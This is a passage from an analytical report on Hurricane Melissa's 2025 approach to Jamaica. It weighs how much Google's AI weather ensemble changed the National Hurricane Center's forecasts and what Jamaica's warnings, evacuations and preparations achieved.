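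In *Tropical Storm Melissa Advisory Number 13* (2025), issued with Friday morning's forecast, the National Hurricane Center said Jamaica's alert might need to be raised to a hurricane warning later that day.

By Friday afternoon an aircraft had found signs that Melissa's centre had re-formed under its thunderstorms, and wind shear had dropped from 25 to 15 knots in a day. Papin raised the forecast peak to 135 knots and wrote that Category 5 was a "distinct possibility". Most of Google's ensemble members now reached Category 5.

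The Meteorological Service of Jamaica issued the hurricane warning at 03:00 UTC on 25 October, which was 10 p.m. on Friday in Jamaica and 86 hours before landfall. In the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 15* (2025), the forecaster, Beven, wrote that the storm was so close that any drift north of the forecast track could bring its centre near or over Jamaica at almost any time between 24 and 72 hours ahead. This reason for urgency did not depend on the storm reaching Category 5.

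Beven's intensity forecast also went against the models. The latest guidance showed a weaker storm than before, mainly because the models' tracks now passed near or over Jamaica's mountains. Beven's track kept the centre at sea for at least 72 hours, so Beven left the forecast peak at 135 knots. The discussion doesn't mention Google's model.

### 25 October: Category 5, but at sea

On Saturday morning, about 40 of Google's 50 ensemble members forecast that Melissa would become a Category 5 hurricane, as they had in previous runs. Papin was "not ready to forecast that intensity yet given the track uncertainty", according to the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 17* (2025). The official forecast peak stayed at 135 knots, and Papin expected Melissa to reach Jamaica as an upper-end Category 4 hurricane.

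Six hours later, 68 hours before landfall, Papin forecast 140 knots, the first official forecast of Category 5. The share of Google's members that reached Category 5 was still about four-fifths, so a change in Google's forecast can't explain the decision. Several other things had changed:

- Melissa's winds had risen from 60 to 80 knots, and satellite and radar images showed an eye forming.
- The models' tracks had moved closer together, and even the GFS now predicted a landfall in Jamaica.
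- The latest run of HAFS-A peaked at Category 5 in 48 hours.

The increase was also only 5 knots, the smallest step NHC uses, while official three-day intensity forecasts in the Atlantic were off by an average of 14.6 knots that year. The forecast that morning already described a catastrophe for households in Jamaica, and Papin stressed that a Category 4 landfall and a Category 5 landfall would differ very little in practice.

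This forecast had Melissa's winds peaking at 140 knots at 18:00 UTC on 27 October, when the storm would still be well south of Jamaica. Twelve hours later, just off the coast, the forecast wind was 130 knots, which is Category 4. Cangialosi and colleagues count the forecast as "almost three days" of notice of a Category 5 landfall in Jamaica, but these numbers don't quite support that. On Sunday morning, two successive discussions still said that Melissa would reach Jamaica as a Category 4 hurricane.

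### 26 to 28 October: Category 5 at the coast

Melissa strengthened by 50 knots in the 24 hours to 09:00 UTC on Sunday, and then its intensification paused. The National Hurricane Center reported that morning that both versions of HAFS now predicted Category 5 shortly before landfall. In the afternoon an aircraft found that Melissa was intensifying again. Google's count had risen to 48 of 50, according to the discussion that cycloneye copied, and HAFS-B predicted landfall at Category 5.

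The first official forecast to place Category 5 winds on Jamaica's coast came at 03:00 UTC on 27 October, 38 hours before landfall. It gave 140 knots at 18.0°N, 77.8°W. The previous forecast had the same peak but no position near the coast, so it did not specify the category at landfall. The length of notice therefore depends on which event is counted. Jamaica had 68 hours' notice that Melissa would probably become a Category 5 hurricane, and about 38 hours' notice that the storm was forecast to strike the island at that strength.

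Melissa reached Category 5 at 09:00 UTC on Monday. Six hours later, the National Hurricane Center (NHC)'s *Hurricane Melissa Advisory Number 25* (2025) warned that total structural failure was likely within the eyewall, the ring of strongest winds, and that the surge could reach 9 to 13 feet. That afternoon, according to NHC's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 26* (2025), an aircraft measured a central pressure near 906 millibars, and data from one dropsonde, an instrument package dropped into the storm, supported surface winds of 155 knots. On Tuesday, as the eye approached, NHC issued short updates between its regular advisories.

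### Google's 80% and "nearly 100%"

According to Lapointe's article, confidence that Melissa would strengthen rapidly and make landfall in Jamaica was about 80% five days ahead and nearly 100% three days ahead. NHC's discussions contain similar percentages, but for a different event and at different times.

Midday on 23 October in Jamaica was five days before landfall. That afternoon's discussion reported that 100% of members reached Category 3 or higher, but did not give the share that made landfall in Jamaica. GDMI's track had just shifted from one side of the guidance to the other. The morning run could have given an 80% chance of landfall, since GDMI's track then crossed the island. That figure is harder to reconcile with the afternoon run, whose average track passed south of the island before turning north near or beyond its western end.

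At three days, about 80% of members reached Category 5. The figure rose to 96% only in the discussion of 26 October, 44 hours before landfall. If Google's percentages refer to Category 5, the discussions date them more than a day later than Lapointe did. If they refer to landfall alone, "nearly 100%" at three days is plausible, but by then nearly all the reliable models predicted a landfall in Jamaica, so Google's would not have stood out.

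A storm can also reach Category 5 and hit Jamaica without being at Category 5 at landfall. Suppose 80% of members reach Category 5 and 95% hit Jamaica. At least 75% must do both at some time, but the share still at Category 5 when they cross the coast could be anything from zero to 80%. A member that peaks at 140 knots offshore and weakens to 130, below Category 5, before reaching the coast counts towards both the 80% and the 95%. The official forecast of 25 October predicted this sequence. Hurricanes often weaken this way when a new eyewall forms outside the old one and replaces it. The forecasters mentioned this process repeatedly and said they could hardly predict it.

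The percentage also depends on the time chosen. In the 24 October forecast, all 50 members reached Category 4 at some point. The next morning Berg, another NHC forecaster, counted 41 that would be at Category 4 or 5 on Monday afternoon.

These figures did not measure NHC's own confidence. On 22 October, when the ensemble was already available, NHC called its track forecast "extremely uncertain". Three days before landfall, Papin saw that 80% of the ensemble showed Category 5, but he declined to forecast it.

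### Scores for the storm

Reinhart reports that, in NHC's scores for Melissa, GDMI beat every other individual model "considerably" on track forecasts and was comparable to the official forecast or slightly better. The official forecast outperformed nearly all the guidance, with an average five-day error of about 100 nautical miles, half the usual error over the previous five years.

The official intensity forecasts had smaller errors than every model, including GDMI, at all ranges up to 96 hours. Forecasters often chose a value at the high end of the guidance, which helped because the storm eventually reached 160 knots.

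The scores come from one storm, and the roughly 20 forecasts that reached five days ahead overlapped heavily. In *Forecast Verification Report*, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) caution that the simple baselines NHC uses to allow for how hard a storm is to forecast are probably less useful for a single storm. They also found that NHC's track errors tend to be smaller for stronger hurricanes, so Melissa's strength from 25 October onwards may explain part of its good score.

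Google's model was less outstanding at predicting rapid intensification than the Melissa story suggests. The season preview by Cangialosi and colleagues plots how well each model predicted rapid intensification in the 2025 Atlantic storms that underwent it. GDMI's symbol overlaps that of HWRF, the older US hurricane model, and the official forecast did better than both. However, the chart tests the ensemble's average, and averaging members that intensify at different times smooths out a sudden jump, a problem that doesn't affect the member counts Papin quoted.

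ECMWF's models did much worse on Melissa's strength. Magnusson and Prates report that some members of the physics-based ensemble predicted rapid intensification in runs between 23 and 25 October, but that the AI ensemble missed it completely. After Melissa had intensified, the central pressure in ECMWF's analyses was wrong by around 60 millibars. WeatherNext Cyclones starts from those analyses, so its forecasts of the storm's strength can't simply have come from them.

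### What NHC would probably have forecast without Google's model

On 22 October, NHC forecast rapid intensification and a Category 4 hurricane, while GDMI showed a weaker storm. By the morning of 23 October, HAFS was showing Category 5, more than a day before a discussion reported that most of Google's members did. Without Google's model, NHC would therefore very probably still have warned of a Category 4 hurricane near Jamaica more than five days ahead.

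The forecasts of 125 to 135 knots on 23 and 24 October depended more on Google. In three of the four discussions that explain those values by naming models, GDMI was the closest aid, and in the fourth the forecast was "more or less in line" with it. HAFS often predicted a storm as strong or stronger, but it took Melissa east of Jamaica, and forecasters had reason to distrust an intensity forecast based on the wrong track. ECMWF had a better track but little skill at intensity. Only Google's ensemble combined a believable track with a very strong storm. Without it, forecasters might have stayed nearer 115 or 120 knots, which is still Category 4.

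Without the model, the first official Category 5 forecast, issued on 25 October, might have come later. Papin might well have issued it at the same hour anyway, because HAFS-A supported it and the storm was visibly strengthening. A more cautious forecaster could have waited, but Melissa reached 100 knots six hours later and 120 knots six hours after that, when Category 5 was the obvious forecast. On that reasoning, the model brought the forecast forward by between zero and about 12 hours.

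The track is harder to judge. From 23 October Papin repeatedly described the official track as a blend of HCCA and GDMI. If it was an even blend, removing GDMI would have moved the track by half the distance between the two models' tracks. Forecasters didn't need Google's model to reject the GFS, which they had called an outlier since the first night. Weathernews (2025), a Japanese weather company that compared eight models after the storm, found that ECMWF's main physics-based forecast from 21 October already brought Melissa ashore in Jamaica, as did the German weather service's. But ECMWF's later runs varied, and one on 24 October kept the storm south or southwest of the island for five days.

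Google's clearest success on track came on 25 October. GDMI and ECMWF's AI model both predicted that Melissa would move west or slightly south of west, while ECMWF's physics-based model and HAFS had it drifting west-northwest towards Jamaica. Melissa moved west-southwest over the next night. This delayed landfall and kept the storm away from the mountains and over very warm water, where it could strengthen. A forecaster with only the physics-based models might have expected an earlier landfall by a weaker storm. Without Google's model, forecasters would still have had ECMWF's AI model to suggest the southward dip, though it was useless for predicting intensity.

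Aircraft supplied much of the evidence that models could not. They found the centre re-forming on 22 October and again on the 24th, measured the tilt that was limiting Melissa's strengthening, and detected the renewed strengthening on the 26th. These observations would have been available to NHC and its regional models without Google.

### Confidence, and hours of warning

Cangialosi and colleagues write in their preview that improved regional models and the new AI ensembles "increased forecasters' confidence to issue more aggressive intensity forecasts", and they give Melissa as a strong example. The forecast discussions support this, since Papin repeatedly cited counts of ensemble members to justify values near the top of the guidance. However, Cangialosi and colleagues credit both kinds of model, and they describe greater confidence without claiming that any alert went out sooner.

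Forecasts of Melissa's strength could have added little warning time to Jamaica's alerts. The hurricane watch came nine hours before the discussion reporting that all 50 ensemble members reached major hurricane strength, and the hurricane warning came 18 hours before the first official Category 5 forecast. Such an alert depends on whether hurricane-force winds are likely to arrive, and by 24 October forecasters expected at least a major hurricane near Jamaica on every plausible track. No later forecast changed the alert, because Jamaica was already under the highest one.

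The long notice was due more to Melissa's slow movement. On 21 October NHC told people to finish preparing by Thursday. It later moved the expected arrival of strong winds to Friday, then to Saturday or Sunday. Alerts that would have given two or three days' notice of a hurricane moving at normal speed gave five days' notice of Melissa.

According to the discussion of 21:00 UTC on 24 October, most of Google's ensemble members reached Category 5. NHC first forecast Category 5 exactly 24 hours later, at 21:00 UTC on the 25th. If it had followed the ensemble at once, that forecast would have come out a day sooner. Papin waited for the track to settle, which was reasonable because a path over the mountains could have produced a much weaker hurricane.

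The Category 5 forecast came out at 4 p.m. Jamaican time on Saturday, when NHC was telling people in Jamaica to complete all preparations that day. At 10 p.m., 62 hours before landfall, NHC changed the message to "Seek shelter now".

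## What Jamaica did before landfall

Jamaica had been preparing for Melissa for four days by 4 p.m. local time on Saturday 25 October, when NHC first forecast a Category 5 hurricane. Alet said an extra day of warning had made life-saving preparations possible, so it matters which forecasts the authorities were acting on. Ministers and agencies often explained their decisions when announcing them. The table lists the main decisions, in Jamaican time.

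| Decision | When | Time to landfall | Forecast or alert cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government puts emergency teams on alert | Tue 21 Oct | 7 days | Tropical storm watch |
| ODPEM calls other agencies together | Thu 23 Oct, 10 a.m. | 122 hours | Hurricane watch |
| Prime minister declares all Jamaica a threatened area | Fri 24 Oct | 4 days | Potential impact of "Tropical Storm Melissa" |
| ODPEM fully activates the national emergency centre | Sat 25 Oct, noon | 72 hours | Rapid strengthening, possibly to Category 4 |
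| Kingston's airport closes | Sat 25 Oct, 9 p.m. | 63 hours | Hurricane warning |
| Montego Bay's airport closes | Sun 26 Oct, noon | 48 hours | Hurricane warning |
| Prime minister orders seven communities to evacuate | Sun 26 Oct | About 2 days | Category 4 hurricane, landfall late Monday or early Tuesday |

### 21 to 24 October: preparing for a tropical storm

Matthew Samuda, the minister of water, environment and climate change, told Parliament on Tuesday 21 October that disaster coordinators were on alert and that 881 shelters would open as needed. The National Works Agency was already checking drains. According to Our Today's *Emergency teams activated as Jamaica braces for Tropical Storm Melissa* (2025), projections that day showed Melissa heading for Hispaniola and perhaps becoming a Category 1 hurricane by Saturday. Samuda hoped the storm would spare Jamaica significant impact, "as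 it appears it may", but urged people to prepare for the worst.

A day later ODPEM reported to the Caribbean Disaster Emergency Management Agency (CDEMA) that it had activated the national response plan, inspected and stocked the shelters, and put trained assessment teams on standby. CDEMA (2025) published that report on 22 October, so the shelters had their supplies about six days before landfall. The health ministry began its public advisories the same day, using messages it had written in advance for any tropical storm. The messages covered medicines, food and water storage, and advice for pregnant, disabled and elderly people.

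More decisions followed Thursday's hurricane watch. ODPEM (2025) announced at 10 a.m. that it was activating its preparedness measures and would meet the works agency and other organisations. The health ministry opened its own emergency centre at the same hour, and public hospitals stopped all but emergency services, according to the Pan American Health Organization's (PAHO) *Hurricane Melissa Situation Report #1* (2025).

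Daryl Vaz, the minister for transport, telecommunications and energy, listed preparations for the country's infrastructure that day (Office of the Prime Minister, *Minister Daryl Vaz Outlines Comprehensive National Readiness Measures*, 2025). The state refinery had more than two weeks of refined fuel and ten days of cooking gas. The state bus company had set aside 30 buses for emergencies. The power company, JPS, had given its critical control and telecoms sites satellite links and 48 hours of backup power. Vaz said 31 overseas line workers had already arrived, while JPS's chief executive, Hugh Grant, spoke of 60 from other Caribbean utilities.

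Grant also said JPS had removed trees along more than 7,000 km of power lines. That is too much work for two days, so most of it must have been done before Melissa formed. Vaz attributed the improvement to lessons from Hurricane Beryl, which hit Jamaica in 2024. The National Water Commission's measures were closer to what can be done with a few days' notice. Our Today reported that it tested and refuelled generators, began filling storage tanks and moved vehicles to higher ground in flood-prone parishes.

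On Friday 24 October, Prime Minister Andrew Holness declared the whole country a threatened area. The *Disaster Risk Management (Declaration of Threatened Area) (Tropical Storm Melissa) Order, 2025* (The Jamaica Gazette, 2025) gave the government legal power to take protective measures, including compulsory evacuation. A second order barred shops from raising the prices of food, water, medical supplies and building materials, with fines of up to J$1 million (about US$6,000), according to the Office of the Prime Minister (2025).

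Nearly all health centres closed at 2 p.m. that day. ODPEM's acting head, Richard Thompson, said the agency was giving special attention to the parishes on the storm's projected path. The first shelter had opened in the eastern parish of St Thomas because an elderly man turned up (ODPEM's *Over 881 Shelters on Standby* (2025)).

The government called Melissa a tropical storm in its orders that Friday because it still was one, but already expected something much worse. At Thursday's briefing, Rohan Brown, who manages weather services at the Meteorological Service, had said that Melissa could become a major hurricane south of Jamaica at the weekend.

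### 25 and 26 October: airports and evacuation

PAHO's first report gives two dates for the national emergency centre's move to Level 3, its highest level of activation: 23 October in the summary and noon on 25 October in the main text. The later date is probably right, because ODPEM announced the move on the afternoon of Saturday 25 October. The Gleaner's *ODPEM activates full emergency operations as Hurricane Melissa threatens Jamaica* (2025) carried the announcement and a forecast from Evan Thompson, the head of the Meteorological Service. He expected rapid strengthening, possibly to Category 4, and landfall by Tuesday morning, which he said left about three days.

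By Saturday morning, the authorities had already moved the residents of three infirmaries in St Ann and Trelawny and were taking homeless people to shelters, according to Francis (2025), in *McKenzie to recommend mandatory evacuations for vulnerable communities*. This is the clearest example of a preparation that needs days of notice and probably protects lives, though Melissa passed well to the west of St Ann.

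Vaz told reporters on Thursday that the airports would close only for a hurricane warning, not for the hurricane watch (The Gleaner, 2025). The warning came on Friday evening, at 8 p.m. according to PAHO and in NHC's advisory at 10 p.m. Kingston's operator still planned to run all of Saturday's flights before closing, citing an 11 a.m. Meteorological Service forecast of tropical-storm-force winds in the east that night (Jamaica Observer, *#EyeOnMelissa*, 2025). The small Ian Fleming airport in St Mary was due to shut at 7 p.m. and Kingston's at 9 p.m. (The Gleaner, *Sangster International Airport in MoBay to close midday Sunday*, 2025). Montego Bay handled 11 more departures on Sunday morning and closed at midday (The Gleaner, *Jamaica's international airports closed as Hurricane Melissa lashes eastern Jamaica*, 2025). An earlier warning would probably not have changed these closing times,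 because the airports set them by when the wind was expected.

Evacuation took longer to decide. On Thursday Desmond McKenzie, the minister of local government, was already asking the people of Port Royal, a fishing town at the mouth of Kingston Harbour, to comply if an order came. On Saturday morning he announced that he would write to Holness to recommend compulsory evacuation, on the advice of ODPEM's acting head. Holness issued the order on Sunday. It named seven places, listed in Office of the Prime Minister's *Mandatory Evacuation Order for Specified Vulnerable Communities* (2025):

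- Port Royal, in Kingston
- Taylor Land (Bull Bay), New Haven and Riverton City, in St Andrew
- Old Harbour Bay, in St Catherine
- Portland Cottage and Rocky Point, in Clarendon

The government could have issued much the same order on Saturday morning. The hurricane warning had been in force overnight, the threatened-area declaration gave the government the legal power, and the responsible minister wanted the order. Issuing it then would have gained up to a day without a better forecast. It might also have made the buses more useful, because by Sunday Vaz expected the bus company to stop its limited service in mid-afternoon due to rising water and poor visibility, although ODPEM (2025) said that buses and police were still ready to help people leave.

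All seven communities lie east of where Melissa came ashore, and four are in or around Kingston, more than 100 km from landfall. None is in St Elizabeth or Westmoreland, the parishes the eye crossed first. This fits the official track of that weekend, which ran too far east. Evan Thompson was also planning around that track when he warned on Sunday that Portmore, a low-lying city across the harbour from Kingston, could expect a storm surge because it would be east of the centre at landfall.

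But the list may have had little to do with the storm's track. These places flood, and the government has long struggled to persuade residents of some of them to leave. McKenzie said Port Royal had not cooperated "whenever there is an event", according to The Gleaner's *McKenzie appeals to Port Royal residents to comply if evacuation orders issued* (2025). A perfect forecast might have added communities in the southwest to the list without removing any. The authorities did send buses to at least one place in St Elizabeth, Flagaman, without making evacuation compulsory there.

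### Whose forecasts the officials cited

In these announcements and briefings, ministers, ODPEM officials and Jamaican forecasters cite the Meteorological Service's bulletins, the formal watch and warning, NHC and Jamaica's radar. None of them mentions Google DeepMind or Weather Lab.

The most specific reference is Brown's, at the briefing on 23 October. He attributed the major-hurricane forecast to a conversation: "We just had a discussion with the National Hurricane Centre" (Office of the Prime Minister's *Meteorological Service Urges Vigilance as Jamaica Braces for Tropical Storm Melissa* (2025)). Google's model could have influenced that conversation without anyone in Kingston knowing its name, but the timing weakens the case. Brown was quoting the storm's 10 a.m. position, so he probably spoke before NHC's 4 p.m. discussion, the first to report that all 50 of Google's ensemble members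 reached major hurricane strength. Google's model contributed little to NHC's first Category 4 forecast, issued on the afternoon of 22 October.

None of the decisions in the table cites a forecast of Category 5. The evacuation order came as much as a day after NHC first forecast Category 5, but the government's announcement described Melissa as a Category 4 hurricane, its strength at the time. ODPEM's *Mandatory Evacuation Order Issued for Several South Coast Communities* (2025) adds that officials expected winds above 100 mph, days of heavy rain, landslides and flash floods. Those hazards would also have justified the order for a Category 3 storm.

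Officials could have had a much earlier hint from Google's public website, if one German analysis is right. Mühr, Sperka and colleagues (2025) write in *Hurricane Melissa (Jamaica, Haiti & Cuba, October 2025)* that on 21 October, the day Samuda told Parliament about a possible Category 1 hurricane, the model gave a 50–60% chance of a Category 5. They give no source for the figure. It is compatible with the fairly weak ensemble average that NHC described a day later, but it is little evidence that Jamaica overlooked a clear signal. If Jamaican forecasters saw the forecast, they didn't say so publicly.

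Samuda later credited a different technology, the new Doppler radar at Coopers Hill. In PreventionWeb's *How investing in resilience prepared Jamaica for Hurricane Melissa*, he says the radar "made a major difference" and that for ten days before landfall the Meteorological Service could warn Jamaicans without depending solely on NHC. According to the article, the radar guided evacuations, the deployment of emergency services and the opening of shelters.

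The ten days can't be right for a radar. Ten days before landfall was 18 October, and Mühr and colleagues report that the thunderstorms that became Melissa crossed the Lesser Antilles on the 19th, more than 1,000 km from Jamaica. A working radar would have helped most from 25 October, by tracking Melissa's rain for three days as the storm moved slowly within about 200 km of the island.

There is also some doubt about how well the radar was working. Samuda called it fully operational on 21 October 2025, and PreventionWeb says it had started up within the previous year. Those statements are hard to reconcile with a report, a year after Melissa, that the radar, which Williams says the government bought in 2020, had been restored. The accounts could all be true if the radar ran during Melissa and needed more work afterwards.

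The PreventionWeb article promotes the Climate Investment Funds, which gave US$7 million for the radar project, and Google's account promotes the company's own model. Each attributes Jamaica's early action to the technology its sponsor paid for, but neither identifies a decision that Jamaica would have made later without that technology.

### Who left and who stayed

Very few people moved early. On Monday 27 October, PAHO reported that 972 people were in 76 shelters and that four of Jamaica's 14 parishes had nobody in their shelters. Since Saturday night, NHC had been advising people in Jamaica to seek shelter.

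On Tuesday morning, a few hours before landfall, McKenzie said that over 6,000 people were in 382 shelters, though the parish figures in the Jamaica Observer (2025) add up to only about 4,700. Both totals are roughly 0.2% of the population. By that evening the number was almost 15,000, according to The Gleaner's *Almost 15,000 Jamaicans in emergency shelters arising from Melissa* (2025). JBA Risk Management's *Hurricane Melissa* (2025), an early summary from a company that models disaster risk, gives a later count of more than 25,000. These two later figures must include people who fled during the storm or after it had wrecked their homes, so they are poor measures of evacuation before landfall.

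Jamaica had enough shelter space, at least nationally. Portland had 54 people in its 59 shelters, and St Ann's 18 shelters were empty. Some schools were reluctant to let people in, and McKenzie publicly named one in Clarendon.

McKenzie was more worried about St Elizabeth. The parish was expected to get the worst of the hurricane, but only 289 people were in its 26 shelters on Tuesday morning. By then, residents were phoning to ask for transport. McKenzie told officials to do whatever they could, but said the evacuation system was "on hold now" because the hurricane was so close. The callers had been under a hurricane warning for more than three days, and another day of warning would have helped them only if they had decided to leave sooner.

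Bus passengers give a rough idea of how people responded to the orders. At midday on Sunday, Margaret Parkes was sitting alone on a bus that had been waiting in Port Royal for almost two hours. She told The Gleaner that she was leaving because she had panic attacks and would otherwise have stayed (*Few leaving flood-prone Port Royal, other areas as Hurricane Melissa Looms*, 2025). Ten people left Old Harbour Bay by bus. Vaz said residents in Flagaman refused to board.

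*Low take-up of disaster relocation in Alligator Pond* (Small, 2025) described a similar scene in Manchester on Monday afternoon. Omar Robinson, a local councillor, had gone through the community sounding a horn, and one person got on the bus. The best response Small reported was in Clarendon, where about 180 people from Rocky Point and Portland Cottage had gone to shelters since the order.

These shelter counts don't include people who went to relatives, such as Parkes, who was going to her daughter's house. The number of people who moved is therefore higher than the official count, possibly much higher.

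The people who stayed gave reporters several reasons:

- Robinson said his constituents' main fear was for their homes while they were away. They planned to move a little way inland if the danger became obvious.
- Roy Brown, a plumber in Port Royal, blamed poor conditions and bad past experiences in government shelters (ARY News' *Fear of mass destruction in Jamaica as Hurricane Melissa churns in*).
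- Jamal Peters, who managed the front desk of a hotel there, thought people preferred to be at home in case a window blew out (Jamaica Observer's *'Not our first hurricane'* (2025)).
- Staying put in a hurricane is a local tradition in Port Royal, according to The Gleaner (2025).

On Monday, McKenzie also had to deny a rumour that shelters charged a fee (Our Today's *Shelters are free and available to all* (2025)).

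Nobody in these interviews said the warning came too late. Better evidence that a hurricane was coming would have done little to help people who were worried about burglars or dirty shelters. Guarding their streets or cleaning the schools used as shelters might have helped more.

Melissa's slow approach could have made the warnings less convincing. The expected arrival kept moving later, from Wednesday night, when Samuda had predicted heavy rain, to Saturday night, when strong winds were expected. Households that prepared for the first date then waited several days, and some residents told the news agency AFP that they would believe in the worst hurricane on record when they saw it. But Port Royal residents had refused to evacuate for earlier, faster storms, so the delay can't be the main reason for refusals there.

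By Monday heavy rain and debris had already shut down several water systems in Portland, Clarendon and Manchester, and some people in Portland had been without water for two or three days. Some preparations remained unfinished despite the extra time. Residents of Bull Bay, one of the places the government was telling people to leave, complained to The Gleaner (2025) that clearing of the Chalky River had begun and then stopped.

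### Hospitals, power and roofs

According to Mühr and colleagues, hurricane-force winds reached only about 40 to 50 km from Melissa's centre. The eye crossed the island from southwest to north in about five hours. Holness declared Jamaica a disaster area on Tuesday. The Gleaner (2025) reported the heaviest flooding, landslides and infrastructure damage in Clarendon, Manchester, St Elizabeth and Westmoreland. The people who stayed in Port Royal were well outside the worst of the wind, which may make the next evacuation order even harder to enforce.

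PAHO's *Hurricane Melissa Situation Report #2* (2025) recorded three deaths by 27 October, before the hurricane arrived, all from injuries during preparations. One was a man struck by a falling tree trunk on Friday. Samuda later put the final toll at more than 50, slightly above NHC's 45.

Hospitals had prepared for longer than almost anyone else, spending five days discharging patients who could safely leave. They had food for three to five days and enough blood for three. On the eve of landfall, 62% of hospital beds nationally were occupied, but the hospital at Savanna-la-Mar in Westmoreland, where Melissa was about to strike, was still 14 patients over capacity.

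Some weaknesses needed more time to fix than any forecast could give. PAHO reported serious generator problems at 18% of health facilities in the western region, mostly machines that needed replacing. At St Ann's Bay Hospital, the digital X-ray machine was not connected to a generator. A few days' warning is enough to fill a fuel tank, and sometimes to repair a starter motor, but buying and installing a generator usually takes longer.

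Black River Hospital, in St Elizabeth, had four days of fuel. It lost power anyway, and staff had to move 75 patients out, according to JBA's summary, which lists four damaged hospitals. Moving them before the storm would have been safer, but officials would have had to expect the building itself to fail and have somewhere better to take the patients. A confident forecast of a Category 5 landfall in the southwest might have persuaded them. The first official forecast of Category 5 winds at the coast came only 38 hours before landfall, when the airports had closed and the roads were getting worse. Of all the preparations in Jamaica, hospital evacuation is where a better forecast of strength and location could have mattered most, and it is slow enough to need the extra day.

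Despite JPS's preparations, more than 530,000 customers, over 77% of the total, had no electricity on Tuesday (Jamaica Observer's *#EyeOnMelissa* (2025)). The extra line workers and vehicles were meant to speed up repairs, so the outage is a poor measure of whether they helped. The tree clearing was meant to prevent outages, and without it the figure might have been higher.

Most of the damage was to buildings. Samuda said nearly 192,000 were damaged, 146,000 of them severely. In the town of Black River, an estimated 90% of homes lost their roofs. Boarding up windows can save a sound house in a moderate hurricane, and a family with an extra day can move furniture and papers to a safer place, but neither keeps a weak roof on in 185 mph winds. Melissa displaced about 30,000 households, according to Our Today's *88 emergency shelters remain open across 9 parishes* (2025). The shelters never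 held even 30,000 people, and two weeks after landfall only about 1,100 people were still in them.

The Red Cross said within about a week that disaster planning had saved lives, according to Jamaica Observer's *Red Cross hopes Jamaica hurricane toll stays 'low'* (2025). WMO noted that deaths were in the dozens and not the thousands, and called this proof of accurate forecasts and early action. That is hard to accept as the full explanation, because if only about 6,000 people were in shelters on the morning of landfall, nearly everyone else stayed at home or with relatives and survived. Advice on how to shelter indoors may have helped them, and so may the narrowness of the band of extreme wind, which missed the capital.

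WMO's later climate report, summarised in Climate Centre's *Hurricane Melissa exemplified both 'growing risks and capacity to anticipate'* (2026), says that "high-quality risk modelling" had informed both disaster preparedness and the financial measures Jamaica took in advance. Unlike forecasts of a single storm, such models estimate how often severe hurricanes will strike over many years and what they will cost. Jamaica had covered part of that risk with insurance and a catastrophe bond issued in 2024. Within days of Melissa, the regional insurance fund confirmed a payout of US$70.8 million, and JBA expected the bond to pay up to US$150 million more. The bond's payout depended on the hurricane's measured strength, regardless of how early it was forecast.

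## What research on warning time implies for Jamaica

An official deciding whether to evacuate a town can act on today's forecast or wait for a more accurate one. Acting early costs money, and the storm may miss, but waiting leaves less time to move people. Researchers have studied this trade-off for decades, mostly in the United States. Their work helps show what Jamaica could have done with another day, or with a more confident forecast of a Category 5 hurricane.

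### When an extra day changes a decision

The usual starting point is the cost-loss rule, which Alet and colleagues also used to value their 1,000-member ensemble. It compares the cost of acting, C, with the average cost of doing nothing, pL, where p is the probability of a strike and L is the loss that acting would prevent. Acting is the cheaper choice when

p > C / L

L covers only what the action can prevent. A roof that will blow off whether or not the family leaves doesn't count.

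The following example uses invented numbers. Evacuating a coastal town costs $2 million and takes 48 hours. If a hurricane hits the town with everyone still there, the avoidable loss is $10 million, including a value for lives. The town should evacuate if the chance of a strike is above 20%.

Two days before the storm, the existing models put that chance at 16%, so the town does not evacuate and its expected loss is $1.6 million. A model as accurate at two days as the existing ones are at one might, for example, give a 55% chance in a quarter of the cases where they give 16%, and a 3% chance in the rest. The town would then evacuate only when the chance is 55%, and its average cost would fall to about $0.7 million.

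The better model does not change the decision on a cheap precaution. If stocking the shelters costs $20,000 and would prevent $1 million of harm, the threshold is 2%, so the town should stock them whether the forecast is 3%, 16% or 55%. The better model also changes nothing if it raises the estimated chance of a strike from 60% to 90%, because the town would evacuate either way. Many of Jamaica's early measures were, like the shelter supplies, cheap enough to justify on a vague forecast.

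Regnier and Harr (2006) pointed out in *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall* that the rule leaves out the option of waiting. They treated preparation as a series of decisions by someone who knows that later forecasts will be better. In the example, suppose the chance of a strike is 25% three days ahead. The rule favours evacuating at once, which costs $2 million. But the town can wait a day and still have time to evacuate. If tomorrow's forecast will put the chance of a strike at either 69% (one time in three) or 3% (two times in three), waiting costs about $0.9 million on average.

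An official who already waits until the last safe moment may not act any sooner with a better model. The decision would come at the same hour but be right more often. A day gained in accuracy can therefore be valuable even if nobody gets an earlier warning.

### False alarms

In *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* (2008), Eva Regnier used a model of storm movement built from historical Atlantic tracks to estimate the trade-off between missed evacuations and false alarms. Officials who accept at most a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes must expect at least 76% of their evacuations to be false alarms, and in some places over 90%. If major population centres could decide 48 hours ahead instead of 72, they would save an average of hundreds of millions of dollars a year in evacuation costs.

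A better model can give a similar benefit without faster evacuations. If its three-day forecasts are as good as the old two-day ones, officials who must decide 72 hours ahead get the accuracy they once had only at 48 hours. Regnier (2020), in *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, used NHC forecasts from 2014 to 2018 to estimate the effect of smaller reductions in lead time. In some regions where officials decide 48 to 72 hours ahead, each six-hour reduction can cut the false alarm rate by more than 10%.

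In the 2025 Atlantic scores, Google's model was 12 hours ahead of NHC's best track consensus at three days. If each six hours gained cut false alarms by a tenth, 12 hours would reduce them from 76 per 100 evacuations to about 62, so most evacuations would still be false alarms. This is a rough estimate that combines separate studies.

False alarms also make the next warning less persuasive. Hallegatte, in *A cost effective solution to reduce disaster losses in developing countries*, gives the example of New Orleans, which evacuated unnecessarily for hurricanes in 1998 and 2004. Those evacuations made it harder to convince residents to leave before Katrina in 2005.

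More accurate forecasts have led to earlier official alerts before. In 2010, NHC lengthened the notice for US hurricane warnings from 24 to 36 hours, and for watches from 36 to 48. According to *NHC increases hurricane forecast lead times* (Masters, 2010), these 12-hour gains were possible because track errors had fallen by more than 50% over 20 years.

On a long coast, earlier warnings also have to cover more coastline. Willoughby (2000), in *Costs and Benefits of Hurricane forecasting*, noted that hurricane conditions affect about 100 miles of US coast on average, while forecasters usually warned more than 400. Jamaica is only about 145 miles long, and its hurricane warning for Melissa covered the whole island, so warning earlier would not have added any coastline. This is a good reason for Jamaica to warn early, as it did.

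### The first day of warning and the fourth

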